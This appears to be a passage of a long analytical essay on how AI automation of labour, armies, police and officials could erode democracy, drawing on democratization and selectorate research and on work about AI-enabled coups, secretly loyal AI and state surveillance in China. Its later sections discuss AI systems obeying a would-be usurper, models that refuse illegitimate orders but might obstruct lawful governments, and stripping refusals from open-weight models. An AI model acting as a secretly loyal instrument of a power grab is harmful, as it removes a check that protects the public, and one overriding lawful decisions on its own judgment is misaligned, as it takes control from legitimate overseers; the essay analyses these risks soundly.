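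Suppose y is £10, T is £5, r is £13 and d is 0.9 (these numbers are invented). With the vote, a poor person would have £15 a year, which is better than the £13 from a revolution. If a revolt is possible in only one year out of ten, money without the vote is worth at most £10.95 a year, so the poor would rather revolt and the elite has to give them the vote. If a revolt is possible in four years out of five, the elite can offer them the equivalent of up to £14.10 a year and keep power by paying them. The elite has to give them the vote only when q, the chance that a revolt is possible in a given year, is below about 56%.

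A working class that is always ready to revolt may get money instead of votes, because it can make sure the payments continue. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, created a welfare state but didn't become a democracy until 1919. Britain and France extended the vote earlier, although their socialist parties were weak.

Much of their historical evidence concerns the timing of reforms and the motives behind them. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's first reform bill in 1831, told parliament his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots in London's Hyde Park preceded the reform of 1867, which increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Sweden's conservatives accepted reform in November 1918, amid mass protests at home and revolutions in Russia and Germany. Public services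 improved after the British reforms. The share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927.

In this model, the elite fears the poor but doesn't depend on their work. If AI did every job, the poor would keep their power over the elite as long as they could still revolt. That power might even grow, since revolution is more tempting when the rich have more wealth to seize.

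### The Swing riots

Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832 is a good test. In the Swing riots, which began in August 1830, farm laborers in southern and eastern England burned haystacks and smashed the threshing machines that were replacing them. In the spring of 1831, voters elected a new House of Commons in what was effectively a referendum on reform.

Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted how many of 2,818 riots took place within 10 kilometers of each of the 244 English constituencies. Each additional riot nearby raised reformers' share of a constituency's seats by about 0.47 percentage points. Reformers' average share rose from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831, and Aidt and Franck attribute about half of this rise to the riots. Multiplying 0.47 by the average of 9.5 riots gives only about 4.5 points, or about a third of the rise, but Aidt and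 Franck's other methods produced effects two to five times as large.

To separate the effect of the riots from existing support for reform, Aidt and Franck used travel time from Sevenoaks, the village in Kent from which the riots spread along the roads. Travel time helps predict how many riots a constituency had, and it has no obvious connection with local opinion about parliament. They also found that constituencies with many riots had been no friendlier to reformers in the 1830 election, which took place before most of the riots. Riots between 50 and 75 kilometers away had no clear effect in 1831, so voters seem to have reacted to violence they could see.

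The election mattered because the reform bill had survived a vote in the previous House of Commons by only 302 to 301. But in an earlier paper, Aidt and Franck found that politicians' own votes on the bill followed petitions, meetings and peaceful demonstrations, not riots.

The rioters themselves got nothing from the act. It gave the vote to town householders with property worth at least £10 a year and to some better-off tenants in the countryside, which increased the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%. Most farm laborers had to wait until 1884 to get the vote.

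This is an uncomfortable precedent for AI. Machines were making these laborers less necessary, so their influence is unlikely to have come from their usefulness. Their riots frightened voters, who then shared power with the class just below their own. The government also needed troops to suppress the riots, and the troops obeyed.

The same pattern appears across Europe. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2011) studied European countries from 1820 to 1938 and measured the threat of revolution in each country by revolutionary events in its neighbors. They found strong support for the idea that this threat led governments to extend the vote. But revolutions also spread ideas and give reformers in neighboring countries an example to follow, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from governments' fear of revolution.

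### Ideas, parties and women's votes

Acemoglu and Robinson reject two other explanations for why elites gave poorer men the vote: that elites came to believe in it, and that one party hoped to win over the new voters. Rousseau and Thomas Paine had readers all over Europe by the early nineteenth century, yet Germany and Sweden became democratic only after the First World War. In Britain, the Conservatives under Benjamin Disraeli passed the reform of 1867 and lost the election the next year. Acemoglu and Robinson admit that losing an election doesn't prove a party wasn't trying to win it, but that motive seems unlikely because the reform added far more voters in the towns than in the countryside, where Conservative support was concentrated.

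A third possibility is that the middle class gave workers the vote to gain allies against the aristocracy. There is little sign of this in Britain, where most middle-class politicians expected workers to use their votes to tax the middle class.

Fear of revolution is a weaker explanation for women's suffrage. British suffragettes cut telegraph lines and bombed railway stations, but they did not seem about to overthrow the government. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute women's suffrage in Britain mostly to changing social values, and add that the rich lost little because it didn't much affect redistribution. So even by their account, half of adults gained the vote mainly for reasons other than the threat of revolution. That is somewhat reassuring, though it may only show that elites follow their principles when they have little to lose.

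### What conscripts won

A government that wants men to risk their lives has a reason to offer them something in return, and several economists have modeled this exchange. In *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008), conscripts fight well only if they have something to gain, so a ruling elite that needs a mass army may promise to share some of its income. According to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), Alesina, Reich and Riboni argue that elites also provided more public goods and took less for themselves. The same elites tried to make their populations more alike, which some people would not have considered a benefit.

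Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested whether conscripts really won the vote. They looked at countries since 1817 in which some men still lacked it. Governments extended the vote to more men 47 times in 1,371 yearly observations. These were the estimated chances of an extension in any given year:

| | At war | At peace |
|---|---|---|
| Conscription | 11.9% | 2.3% |
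| No conscription | about 1.5% | about 1.5% |

Conscription seems to have helped men win the vote only when conscripts were in danger. It had no similar effect on votes for women, whom hardly any country conscripted. This fits the idea that governments were rewarding men for their service. But with only 47 extensions of the vote in total, the wartime figure must depend on a small number of cases.

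Ingesson and colleagues also found no sign that conscription turned dictatorships into democracies. Germany may show why. All men over 25 got the vote when the country unified in 1871, just after a war fought with conscripts. But parliament couldn't appoint ministers, and landlords controlled how people in the countryside voted. In selectorate theory's terms, the winning coalition hardly grew even though the selectorate grew a great deal.

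A government can also conscript soldiers without offering them much in return. Napoleon forced tens of thousands of civilians into his army every year. *Drafting the Great Army* recounts that many dodged the draft, but he still raised the armies with which he fought most of Europe.

The need for mass armies has already come and gone once. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) covers thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Their average wartime force grew from about 95,000 troops in the seventeenth century to 2.8 million in the twentieth. Onorato and colleagues think the main reason was the railway. Before railways, an army of millions would have run out of food within days or weeks wherever it stopped. Each additional 1,000 kilometers of track was associated with about 44,000 more troops.

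During wars, the share of the population in the armed forces was about two percentage points higher after 1859, when railways first played a large part in a war. It fell by about as much after 1970, around when cruise missiles and other precise weapons became practical. The size of the fall is uncertain because the great powers fought few wars after that.

Democracy spread in the late twentieth century even as governments came to need fewer citizens as soldiers, which suggests that this need was not the only reason people kept their votes. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and nobody lost the vote as a result. The United States had lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, partly because it was drafting men for Vietnam who were too young to vote, and it kept the lower age after the draft ended.

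This is only partly reassuring, because when the US government no longer needed most young men as soldiers, it still needed them as workers and taxpayers. AI could reduce all three needs at once.

### Scarce workers and new schools

If being useful gives workers influence, they should gain the most when labor is scarce. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century, and survivors could often demand better terms. In 2021, Gingerich and Vogler compared parts of Germany and found that the places that lost more people developed more inclusive local government and a more equal distribution of land. Five centuries later, in the 1871 election, those places gave fewer votes to the conservatives who represented big landowners.

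Workers were also scarce farther east, in Poland and Russia, because there were so few people for so much land, but over the following centuries landlords there tied the peasants to the land. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that this should be expected where land is plentiful, because free workers can leave and farm for themselves. A landlord then has to pay them nearly everything they produce, so he gains far more by forcing them to stay. The same reasoning applies to slavery in the Americas.

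Being needed therefore gives people influence only if they can refuse to work. If AI made human labor worthless, others would have one less reason to bargain with free workers, but rulers would also have one less reason to enslave people. A nurse in a democracy would be worse off in this respect, while a forced laborer might be better off, unless the ruler found it even easier to mistreat people he had no use for.

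Schools are the best example of a public service that employers might want for their own reasons. In 2006, Galor and Moav argued that industrialists came to support public education because their new machines required skilled workers. Members of the British parliament from counties with more skill-intensive industries were more likely to vote for the Education Act of 1902.

But Paglayan's research on the last two centuries suggests that mass primary schooling often came before democracy, and that rulers wanted it largely to teach children obedience, especially after civil wars had frightened them. Prussia's kings made schooling compulsory in the eighteenth century, when they didn't need votes and their country had little industry. Some of Acemoglu and Robinson's own figures support this account. In France, primary enrollment rose from 51% to 68% under Napoleon III, who had come to power in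 a coup.

If AI made workers' skills unnecessary, a government that runs schools to teach those skills might close many of them, while one that runs schools to produce obedient citizens would have reason to keep them open, perhaps with more lessons in loyalty and fewer in mathematics. School enrollment might therefore be a poor guide to how well a government was treating its people.

Workers may also have gained public services through their political support, regardless of the value of their labor. Rasmussen and colleagues found in 2024 that regimes backed by urban workers expand welfare. The finding fits selectorate theory, but it doesn't show whether urban workers would have become essential supporters without the factories that brought them together.

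### Garfinkel's valley

In *Is democracy a fad?* (2021), Ben Garfinkel extends Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning to automation. He notes that states have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last two centuries. The democracies of ancient Greece also lasted a couple of centuries before disappearing.

Garfinkel thinks industry may explain much of the recent spread of democracy. In a farming society, the rich own land, which a democratic majority could easily divide among the poor. A factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also gain from having educated workers, so they mind paying for schools less than landlords would. Industrial elites therefore have less to lose from democracy than landlords did. Industry also brings people together in cities, where they can organize more easily,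 so refusing them democracy is more dangerous.

Automation could reverse most of this. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Garfinkel expects that elites would need workers less and fear protests less. He also thinks that many people might live on welfare payments and demand more radical redistribution, since wealth would so plainly be unrelated to merit. He compares the present to a small valley between industrialization and automation in which democracy can grow. He gave about a four in five chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies a thousand years from now.

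That number comes mostly from the historical record, and Garfinkel says that economic theories make the picture less clear. Two hundred years is a short time, but a trend that old can continue for much longer, as the spread of Christianity and Islam did. The economic argument also has a gap, because in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, greater inequality makes a revolution more attractive, which pushes elites toward democracy. Garfinkel's conclusion requires machines to be so good at stopping revolts that this pressure no longer matters.

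### Whether democracy still needs what created it

Garfinkel's argument is mostly about why elites would allow democracy to begin. But many countries are already democracies, and what led to democracy may not be what sustains it. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of the research on automation and democracy, treats how democracy begins and how it survives as separate questions.

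Von Knebel attributes the rise of democracy mainly to economic growth that reduced inequality, the need for large armies, and the growing value of educated workers. Democracies then lasted because their economies grew faster than those of dictatorships, they won more of their wars, and they used information better than Soviet central planners could. Von Knebel concludes that AI threatens nearly all of these advantages. Dictators might gain the most from better use of information, since AI could centrally process information that Soviet planners could not.

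The review's distinction is useful, but its conclusion is less surprising than it seems because von Knebel deliberately concentrated on causes that automation is likely to affect and mostly set aside others, such as democratic neighbors and earlier experience of political pluralism. Von Knebel also doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy, partly because countries where many people own guns are no more likely to be democratic. This is weak evidence because people can threaten revolt without guns, as the Swing rioters showed by doing much of their damage with fire.

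Acemoglu and Robinson's model can't show whether the threat of revolt has to continue, because it assumes that nobody can take the vote away once the poor have it. They defend this assumption by arguing that it becomes harder to exclude people after political parties have formed. Their own account of France contains a counterexample. The revolution of 1848 brought in universal male suffrage, but the army then crushed the workers of Paris, and in 1850 parliament took the vote from 2.8 million men. Louis Napoleon's coup followed a year later. French democracy had lasted less than four years, which gave parties and habits little time to form.

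Ingesson and colleagues found no evidence that conscription helps democracies survive or protects them from coups. Whatever conscripts did to win the vote, later generations didn't have to continue serving to keep it.

The most hopeful evidence comes from rich countries. In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, Boix (2021) reports that 69 democracies broke down between 1800 and 2007. About half had incomes below $2,500 per person, and none had an income above $10,000. Boix argues that losing an election matters less to people who are well off, because they can pay higher taxes without much hardship, so overthrowing the government isn't worth the trouble. Elections also push politicians to respond when a new technology harms many voters, for example by paying for retraining or restricting the technology.

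Boix therefore considers a full collapse of democracy unlikely in rich countries, even if AI makes incomes much less equal. He worries more that the owners of AI will use their money to influence politicians. Poorer countries have worse prospects because many of them attract factories by offering cheap labor, and companies might bring those factories home once robots can run them. That would leave poorer countries with less growth and more conflict over what remained.

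But most people in the rich democracies of the past had jobs, so those countries' record may be a poor guide to a time when most people's work is worth little.

Boix and von Knebel also disagree about whether the owners of AI could escape high taxes by moving abroad. Boix expects they could, because digital know-how moves easily between countries, so they would have less reason to fear a democratic majority. Von Knebel worries that computing power and data might be as hard to move as oil.

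Many of today's democracies are much younger and poorer than the ones Boix considers safe, so France in 1850 may be a better guide to their future than the United States after the draft ended.

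## Replacing soldiers, police and officials

A general who wants to clear a crowd from the streets has to order soldiers to do it, and they may refuse. Their jobs and those of tank commanders are among the few whose automation could directly shrink a winning coalition.

### Manila, February 1986

Ferdinand Marcos had been president of the Philippines for twenty years when he called an early election for February 1986, which he expected to win or rig. He declared himself the winner, although election monitors disagreed. His opponent, Corazon Aquino, led a rally of two million people and called for strikes and boycotts. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth) describes what happened next.

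Marcos discovered that a group of officers was plotting against him. The officers barricaded themselves in two military camps, where General Fidel Ramos joined them. They might well have lost a fight, but the archbishop of Manila asked the public to protect them, and hundreds of thousands of unarmed people, including nuns and priests, stood between the camps and Marcos's tanks. The troops retreated, and soldiers around the country mutinied. Aquino took the oath of office on February 25, and American helicopters flew Marcos out that evening.

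The soldiers' refusal was one of several causes of Marcos's fall. The church had turned against him, and the United States had told him it would stop paying for his government. Still, the tank crews could have cleared the road if they had been willing to drive into the crowd.

In Burma two years later, the soldiers obeyed. They killed more than a thousand demonstrators in three days. The opposition won the 1990 election by a landslide, and the junta ignored the result.

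### How much refusal matters

Stephan and Chenoweth collected data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. They counted a defection only when the security forces stopped obeying orders on a large scale. Among the 94 nonviolent campaigns in their analysis, those with defections were 46 times more likely to succeed than those without.

The figure of 46 is a ratio of odds. It can't be a ratio of probabilities, because more than half of all nonviolent campaigns succeeded. If one campaign succeeded for every two that failed without defections, 23 would succeed for every one that failed with defections. The chance of success would rise from 33% to 96%.

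The true effect of defection is probably smaller than it appears. Soldiers tend to abandon a ruler who already looks beaten, and the data don't show whether the defections or the ruler's weakness came first. Stephan and Chenoweth say their design can't establish causation. About 48% of the successful nonviolent campaigns had no large-scale defection. In many of the Eastern European revolutions of 1989, civilians and officials may have withdrawn their support while the security forces did not.

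Soldiers can also refuse by standing by and not carrying out orders to repress. *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* (Gates, Dahl and Nygård, 2016) counts this as defection. It finds that widespread defection in this broader sense also ends nonviolent campaigns fairly quickly and makes them much more likely to succeed. A machine wouldn't hold back in this way unless somebody had designed it to.

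It is less clear that protesters can cause defections by staying peaceful. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, call the evidence "limited and mixed", partly because earlier studies grouped different kinds of disloyalty together. Stephan and Chenoweth themselves found no significant effect of nonviolent methods on defection.

### Soldiers chosen for loyalty

Dictators have long tried to build security forces that won't refuse orders. *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* (Chin, Song and Wright, 2022) scores dictatorships from 1946 to 2010 on how far the dictator had made the security forces personally loyal, for example by promoting officers for loyalty or creating a private paramilitary force.

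Major nonviolent uprisings began in 3.8% of the years studied. A one-standard-deviation increase in the loyalty score lowered that chance by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points. When people did rise up, governments with personally loyal forces repressed them more harshly, especially in the first year. Transitions to democracy were also rarer.

After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein created the Special Republican Guard under his son Qusay and filled it with relatives and members of loyal tribes. These men could expect to lose everything if he fell. Saddam survived repeated uprisings in the 1990s and stayed in power until a foreign invasion removed him.

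This may be the closest past parallel to security forces made up of loyal AI systems, but human loyalty has drawbacks. Favoring some units makes others resentful. In Libya, Syria and Yemen in 2011, some forces stayed with the ruler while others deserted, and civil war followed. In *Military Defection*, Dahl (2016) even found defection more likely under rulers who had taken many measures to protect themselves from their own forces. Chin and colleagues note that officers chosen for loyalty may also be less competent. A ruler with AI forces might avoid both problems, since the machines would have no careers to resent losing and could be both skilled and obedient.

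### Loyal machines in a democracy

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI would let a leader replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey one person. It also warns that AI systems could be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command, or that a few people could have sole use of the most capable systems. The first risk bears most directly on the winning coalition, because a leader could eventually use openly loyal AI systems to replace even the allies who had helped in taking power.

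They think this could happen in established democracies, where military coups have been rare. In AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson points out that American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect other soldiers to be too. Soldiers would probably refuse to help a president break the law.

In a democracy, the size of what selectorate theory calls the winning coalition depends on soldiers and officials, even though they don't choose the president. A president needs 40 million votes only as long as soldiers and officials would refuse to keep a defeated president in office. If machines that obeyed the president did their jobs, the number of essential supporters could fall directly from 40 million to a handful.

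Even a democracy might build such machines, because a president is often the lawful commander of the armed forces and it could seem natural to have military AI follow presidential orders. The designers might tell it to follow the law as well, without settling what it should do when an order conflicts with the law. In a constitutional crisis, even judges and legislators may disagree about what the law requires. A war could also push a government to deploy the machines before anyone had resolved these questions.

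Officials can also delay, report or refuse an improper order. Replacing the staff of an electoral commission with loyal AI could therefore do more damage to accountability than automating a much larger tax office.

Control of the army hasn't always been enough to stay in power. Davidson mentions military rulers in Ghana who handed power back after widespread dissatisfaction, because they couldn't run the country without the rest of society. AI that could do the rest of society's work would weaken that check too.

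The argument is about technology that did not exist when Forethought published it, and the scenarios illustrate the argument but don't test it. Forethought doesn't claim that AI systems will be loyal to leaders by default. It expects considerable pressure to make military and government systems follow the law.

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

Armies, police forces and civil services still depended on people in late 2026. Forethought described the military AI of 2025 as designed to follow instructions, with human operators responsible for keeping its use legal. Drones had transformed the fighting in Ukraine, but crews had to launch and repair them, and infantry still held territory.

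Office work was closer to automation. AI had improved quickly on freelance projects that resemble some of what officials do, such as drafting documents and analyzing data, so civil services might automate well before armies do. The heavy cuts to US government jobs in 2025 came from a political drive to shrink the government, so they aren't good evidence that automation had begun.

The number of people who must agree before armed machines can act would be a more useful measure of this danger than staff numbers, since an army could keep most of its soldiers and still lose most of its ability to refuse orders.

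### When allies can restrain a ruler

Dictators often share power with councils and legislatures that could restrain them. In *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, Boix and Svolik explain this with a model. The ruler needs a coalition that holds at least a share k of all the power in the country. The ruler controls a share x directly, so the allies must supply k − x.

Suppose k is 60% and x is 10%. The allies then hold 50%, and everyone outside the coalition holds the remaining 40%. A rival coalition also needs 60%, so it has to win over allies who hold 20%, or two fifths of the ruler's allies. In general, the fraction of allies who must rebel is

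(2k − 1)/(k − x).

If AI forces increase the power that the ruler controls directly, this fraction rises:

| Power the ruler controls | Power the allies hold | Share of allies who must rebel |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 40% |
| 30% | 30% | 67% |
| 40% | 20% | 100% |

Once x passed 40%, no coalition could replace the ruler, because everyone else combined would hold less than 60%. The ruler would still need some allies until x reached 60%, but those allies could no longer threaten to replace the ruler. By this reasoning, a ruler could escape the allies' control without automating the whole army.

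Allies need the threat of rebellion because no court can make a dictator keep a promise. But when the ruler says there is less money to share this year, the allies can't easily tell whether it's true. A council that meets regularly and sees the accounts spares them from having to consider rebellion in every bad year. The council benefits the ruler too, but it works only while the allies could punish the ruler for ignoring it.

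Boix and Svolik give the example of the Soviet Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, which made decisions collectively until Stalin's purges of 1936–38 left him strong enough to rule alone. Its formal rules hardly changed, but Stalin now settled matters with four to eight people he chose, often late at night and without records. When his health declined and he was often away from Moscow, the others began to meet regularly again, including 39 times in 1950.

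Their statistical evidence, from a 2009 version of the paper, is less direct. They assumed that a dictator needs fewer allies when the economy depends on a single product, because one product is easier to control than many. Each year, dictators without a legislature had about a 1 in 8 chance of creating one if the economy was highly diversified, and about a 1 in 28 chance if it exported only one product. But oil exports, which should work the same way, had no significant effect. Dictators with a legislature faced about one eighth the risk of a coup that those without one did, although rulers who already felt secure may have been more willing to allow a legislature.

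### Why fewer insiders can be stronger

Kaire (2022) argues in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain* that a few allies with common interests constrain a dictator more than many allies who distrust one another. A large coalition may have plenty of power but be unable to agree on when to act or who should rule next.

Kaire scored insiders in 204 autocracies between 1946 and 2017 on the power they held (P) and their cohesion (C), and estimated their ability to act together as

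P + C × P.

In an invented example, insiders with a power score of 0.8 and a cohesion score of 0.2 get a combined score of 0.96. Insiders with less power (0.6) but more cohesion (0.8) get 1.08.

Mexico's ruling party shows how a leader can gain power by having alternatives to his existing supporters. Reforms in 1977 and 1983 brought opposition parties and local leaders into the system. Miguel de la Madrid, president for much of the 1980s, recalled that the reforms increased his own power because the party's old guard realized he now had other options. The coalition had become broader but less able to restrain him.

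Kaire's measure of insiders' influence predicted autocracies' respect for human rights better than two earlier measures. This suggests that strong insiders can benefit other people too. But the measure also treats independent courts as a source of division among insiders, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the public is well protected.

Whether a smaller coalition leaves the ruler freer therefore depends on who gets the power of the people who leave. If the general dismisses six of his twelve commanders and the other six take over their troops, those six may be better able to restrain him than the twelve were. If AI units that answer to the general replace the dismissed commanders' troops, he gains the power himself. Cohesion doesn't help allies who have no power. Kaire gives the example of North Korea, where the elite is cohesive but the leader shares so little power that the elite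 can hardly challenge him.

### Technicians, suppliers and rival systems

Machines need repairs, fuel, spare parts and new software. The people who provide these could replace soldiers as essential supporters. There might be only a few hundred of them, and they might know one another well, which by Kaire's reasoning would make them harder to ignore.

However, their refusal would usually take effect more slowly. A tank crew can stop a tank at once by refusing to advance, but a mechanic who stops repairing tanks might not affect the fighting for weeks, and the crisis in Manila was over in days. Technicians who could switch the machines off would have much more influence, but a cautious ruler would try to let very few people do that. If AI learned to do the repairs too, only outside suppliers might be left to refuse, as with the seized data centers, and their reasons for refusing to sell might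 have little to do with how the ruler treated the public.

A government could also divide control of military AI from the start. Forethought recommends that armies use AI from several independent developers and that no single person be able to command enough of it to seize power. In Boix and Svolik's terms, this would limit the share of power that the leader controls directly.

Rival AI systems in the security forces would restrain a president only if people with some independence controlled them, such as state governors or a legislature. If the army, the police and the border guards bought AI from different companies but all took orders from the president, the variety would do more to guard against a faulty product than to restrain the president. Dictators have often divided their armies to keep them from uniting against the ruler. A study summarized by Peace Science Digest found that the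 likelihood of defection during an uprising falls from 76% to 14% when a country's security forces are moderately rather than minimally specialized.

### Machines that refuse

AI systems might themselves refuse to help someone seize power illegitimately. In the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, Anthropic writes that illegitimate seizures of power have needed the cooperation of many people, and that replacing those people with AI could remove an important check. Anthropic wants Claude to provide a similar check by refusing to help with such a seizure, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

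A machine that refused reliably could be a stronger check than a soldier, because nobody could bribe or threaten it. But machines' refusals would be less independent of one another than soldiers' are. Suppose an unlawful order needs ten army units to obey, and each has a one in five chance of refusing. If the units decide separately, all ten will obey only about 11% of the time. If they run copies of the same AI model and react alike, all ten will obey 80% of the time. Soldiers also watch what others do, so the difference would be smaller in practice, but a single flaw in a model could affect every machine that used it.

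The model would also have to recognize illegitimate orders, which could be hard because some steps toward seizing power look like ordinary politics and the model might have little information about the situation. If it refused too readily, it could obstruct an elected government acting lawfully, and its designers would in effect have a veto that voters never gave them.

Whoever trained the model would largely control whether it refuses. In its constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, because a model may have flawed values that its developers need to correct. So Claude can decline a task, but it shouldn't resist retraining. A government could try to force a company to retrain its model, or buy one from a more compliant company. It could also take a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) are public and train the refusals out.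 The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, so a specialized military system might follow different rules.

Whether AI systems refused a leader's orders would therefore still depend on people. If the leader needed a developer's cooperation to change how the systems behaved, the few people who could approve the change would become essential supporters. Otherwise, the systems' current tendency to refuse would offer little protection, because the leader could remove it.

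## Repression, surveillance and the fear of revolt

A military ruler needs obedient soldiers most during mass protests. These are rare in most countries, but the possibility of them affects how he governs in quiet years too. In selectorate theory, a leader who fears a revolt has reason to enlarge the winning coalition, while one who fears a coup has reason to shrink it. If AI made revolt hopeless, leaders would lose this reason to enlarge the coalition but might still fear a coup, and so have reason to shrink it.

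### Two kinds of fear

A revolt comes from people outside the coalition. The leader can calm them with public goods, and once she is paying for those, a larger coalition costs her little extra. She also has to worry about whether her supporters will defend her, join the revolt or remove her themselves. In 2019, after weeks of mass protest, insiders forced out Algeria's Abdelaziz Bouteflika and Sudan's Omar al-Bashir, which weakened the protests.

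A coup comes from the leader's own supporters, and public goods such as better roads won't satisfy a commander who wants to be president. So the leader purges the supporters she distrusts and can use the money saved to pay the rest. Her fear of a coup has little to do with how the public is faring. Robert Mugabe ruined Zimbabwe's economy and still kept the army's loyalty for most of his 37 years in power. His supporters turned on him when his health was failing and his wife looked likely to succeed him.

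### Testing for revolts that never happened

A study that counts only actual revolts will miss leaders who prevented one by giving way in time. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith addressed this problem in two steps, using about 7,400 yearly observations from some 160 countries.

They first estimated each leader's risk of facing a revolution or a coup in a given year, based on the size of the coalition, recent protests, economic conditions, and the leader's age, health and time in office. They then used these risks to predict how the newer index of W, which runs from 0 to 1, changed between the year before and two years after.

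Winning coalition size (W) rose by about 0.014 when the estimated risk of revolution was ten percentage points higher, and fell by about 0.039 when the risk of a coup was ten points higher. Fear of revolution enlarged small and mid-sized coalitions and fear of a coup shrank mid-sized ones, while the largest coalitions hardly changed.

The estimated risks predicted these changes about as well as actual revolutions and coups did. The actual events did slightly better in a simple version of the test, but the estimated risks did better in a version that let the effects vary with coalition size. The second version fit the data better overall, and in it actual revolutions and coups had no consistent effect on coalition size.

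This is decent support for the theory, with two reservations. Protests, recessions and a leader's illness might change a country's institutions directly, and under this method those changes would still count as effects of the leader's fear. The risk estimates are also rough, because the factors behind them explain less than a tenth of the variation within countries. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expected this, reasoning that leaders prevent the dangers they can see coming. They may be right, but then poor predictions can't count against the theory.

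### If revolt became hopeless

If AI surveillance cut a country's risk of revolution from 20% a year to zero, these estimates imply that W would be about 0.03 lower after three years than it otherwise would have been. That is a small change, though it might add up if the risk stayed at zero. The estimate also comes from a world in which revolt was nearly always possible, so it may understate what would happen if rulers knew revolt was impossible.

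The leader would still fear her insiders, and she would no longer have a reason not to purge them. But AI could monitor commanders as closely as it monitors students, and commanders would no longer be able to side with a crowd the way the mutineers did in Manila. If her fears of insiders and of revolt both faded, the leader would have little reason to change the coalition, so a small one might stay small.

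Countries in the middle, with real elections but weak parties and courts, are probably the most exposed. The typical unexplained change over three years is about three times as large when W is 0.4 as when it is 0.8.

### Surveillance in China

Dictators have trouble finding out who hates them, because those people have good reason to keep quiet. Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that this ignorance benefits the public. A ruler who can't identify the few people likely to organize a protest has to keep everyone else content enough not to join it, and public goods are a cheap way to do that. If surveillance identifies these people, the ruler can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

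Xu tested this on China's Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that the government built in stages. The first stage linked population databases to ID scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner bought a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the trip. About 40 of China's 320 or so prefectures had finished this stage by 2005. Counties in those prefectures then spent 4% to 12% more on police, prosecutors and courts than counties elsewhere.

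The average county with the system spent about 29 million yuan more on security than it would have without it, and about 31 million less on welfare. Welfare spending still grew in these counties, but more slowly than elsewhere. The savings on welfare and other services were larger than the extra spending on security, so security spending can't fully explain them.

The second stage added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts. Each detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year; the average was 0.13. They also had 2.4% fewer hospital beds than they would otherwise have had, and their grain harvests were nearly 5% lower. Xu counts the lower harvests as a loss of public goods because county governments support farming. That seems a doubtful measure, since places that install city cameras may also be building over their fields.

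Neither stage had a clear effect on schools. This fits the argument that rulers keep paying for public goods that make workers more productive, but Chinese counties are also required to fund compulsory education.

### Facial recognition and protest

The Golden Shield's early stages used little that people would now call AI. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied facial recognition using government purchasing records and news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. In the three months after an outbreak of unrest, local police bought more facial recognition and more high-resolution cameras to use with it.

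Showing that the technology then reduced protest is harder, because police buy it where they expect trouble. To address this, Beraja and colleagues used changes in the weather, which make protests more or less likely, especially when there is unrest elsewhere in the country. In places with substantially more police AI (one standard deviation), weather that favored protest had about a quarter less effect on protest. Where police had also bought more cameras, it had about half the effect.

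AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect competent local government. But the basic estimate is only weakly significant, and Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. The police also hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI, leaving fewer people who could refuse an order.

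Police purchases also helped China's AI industry. Companies that won a police contract after local unrest had produced about 49% more software two years later, including products for ordinary businesses, and became three times as likely to start exporting. A ruler whose country has no AI industry can therefore import software that Chinese police contracts helped to fund.

Chatbots may make state surveillance even easier. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) points out that widely available language models can sort texts, map social networks and write code, all of which are part of existing state surveillance. Russia's Oculus system, for example, automatically detects banned content online and monitors people who share it.

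The effects of surveillance might not last. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that constant monitoring makes people in China follow rules more carefully at first, but that they then get used to it and reassess the risk of getting caught.

### When technology helps both sides

Citizens can also use technology to challenge governments. Protesters in the Arab Spring organized on social media, and AI could help people translate appeals, plan strikes or search leaked records for evidence of corruption. Hopes that technology would empower citizens were common in the early 2010s. Steven Feldstein, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the move since then toward targeted surveillance, internet blocking and disinformation as a major reversal.

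Dragu and Lupu (2021), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, model what happens when technology makes both repression and protest cheaper. The government chooses how hard to work at stopping the opposition before it can organize, and the opposition chooses how hard to work at organizing. Let r be the chance that the government stops the opposition early, and m the chance that an opposition it fails to stop goes on to win. The government then falls with probability

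(1 − r)m.

In a simple version, winning is worth 1 to either side, the government's effort costs r²/2t and the opposition's costs m²/2t, where t is the level of technology. Each side's best choice depends on the other's:

r = tm and m = t(1 − r).

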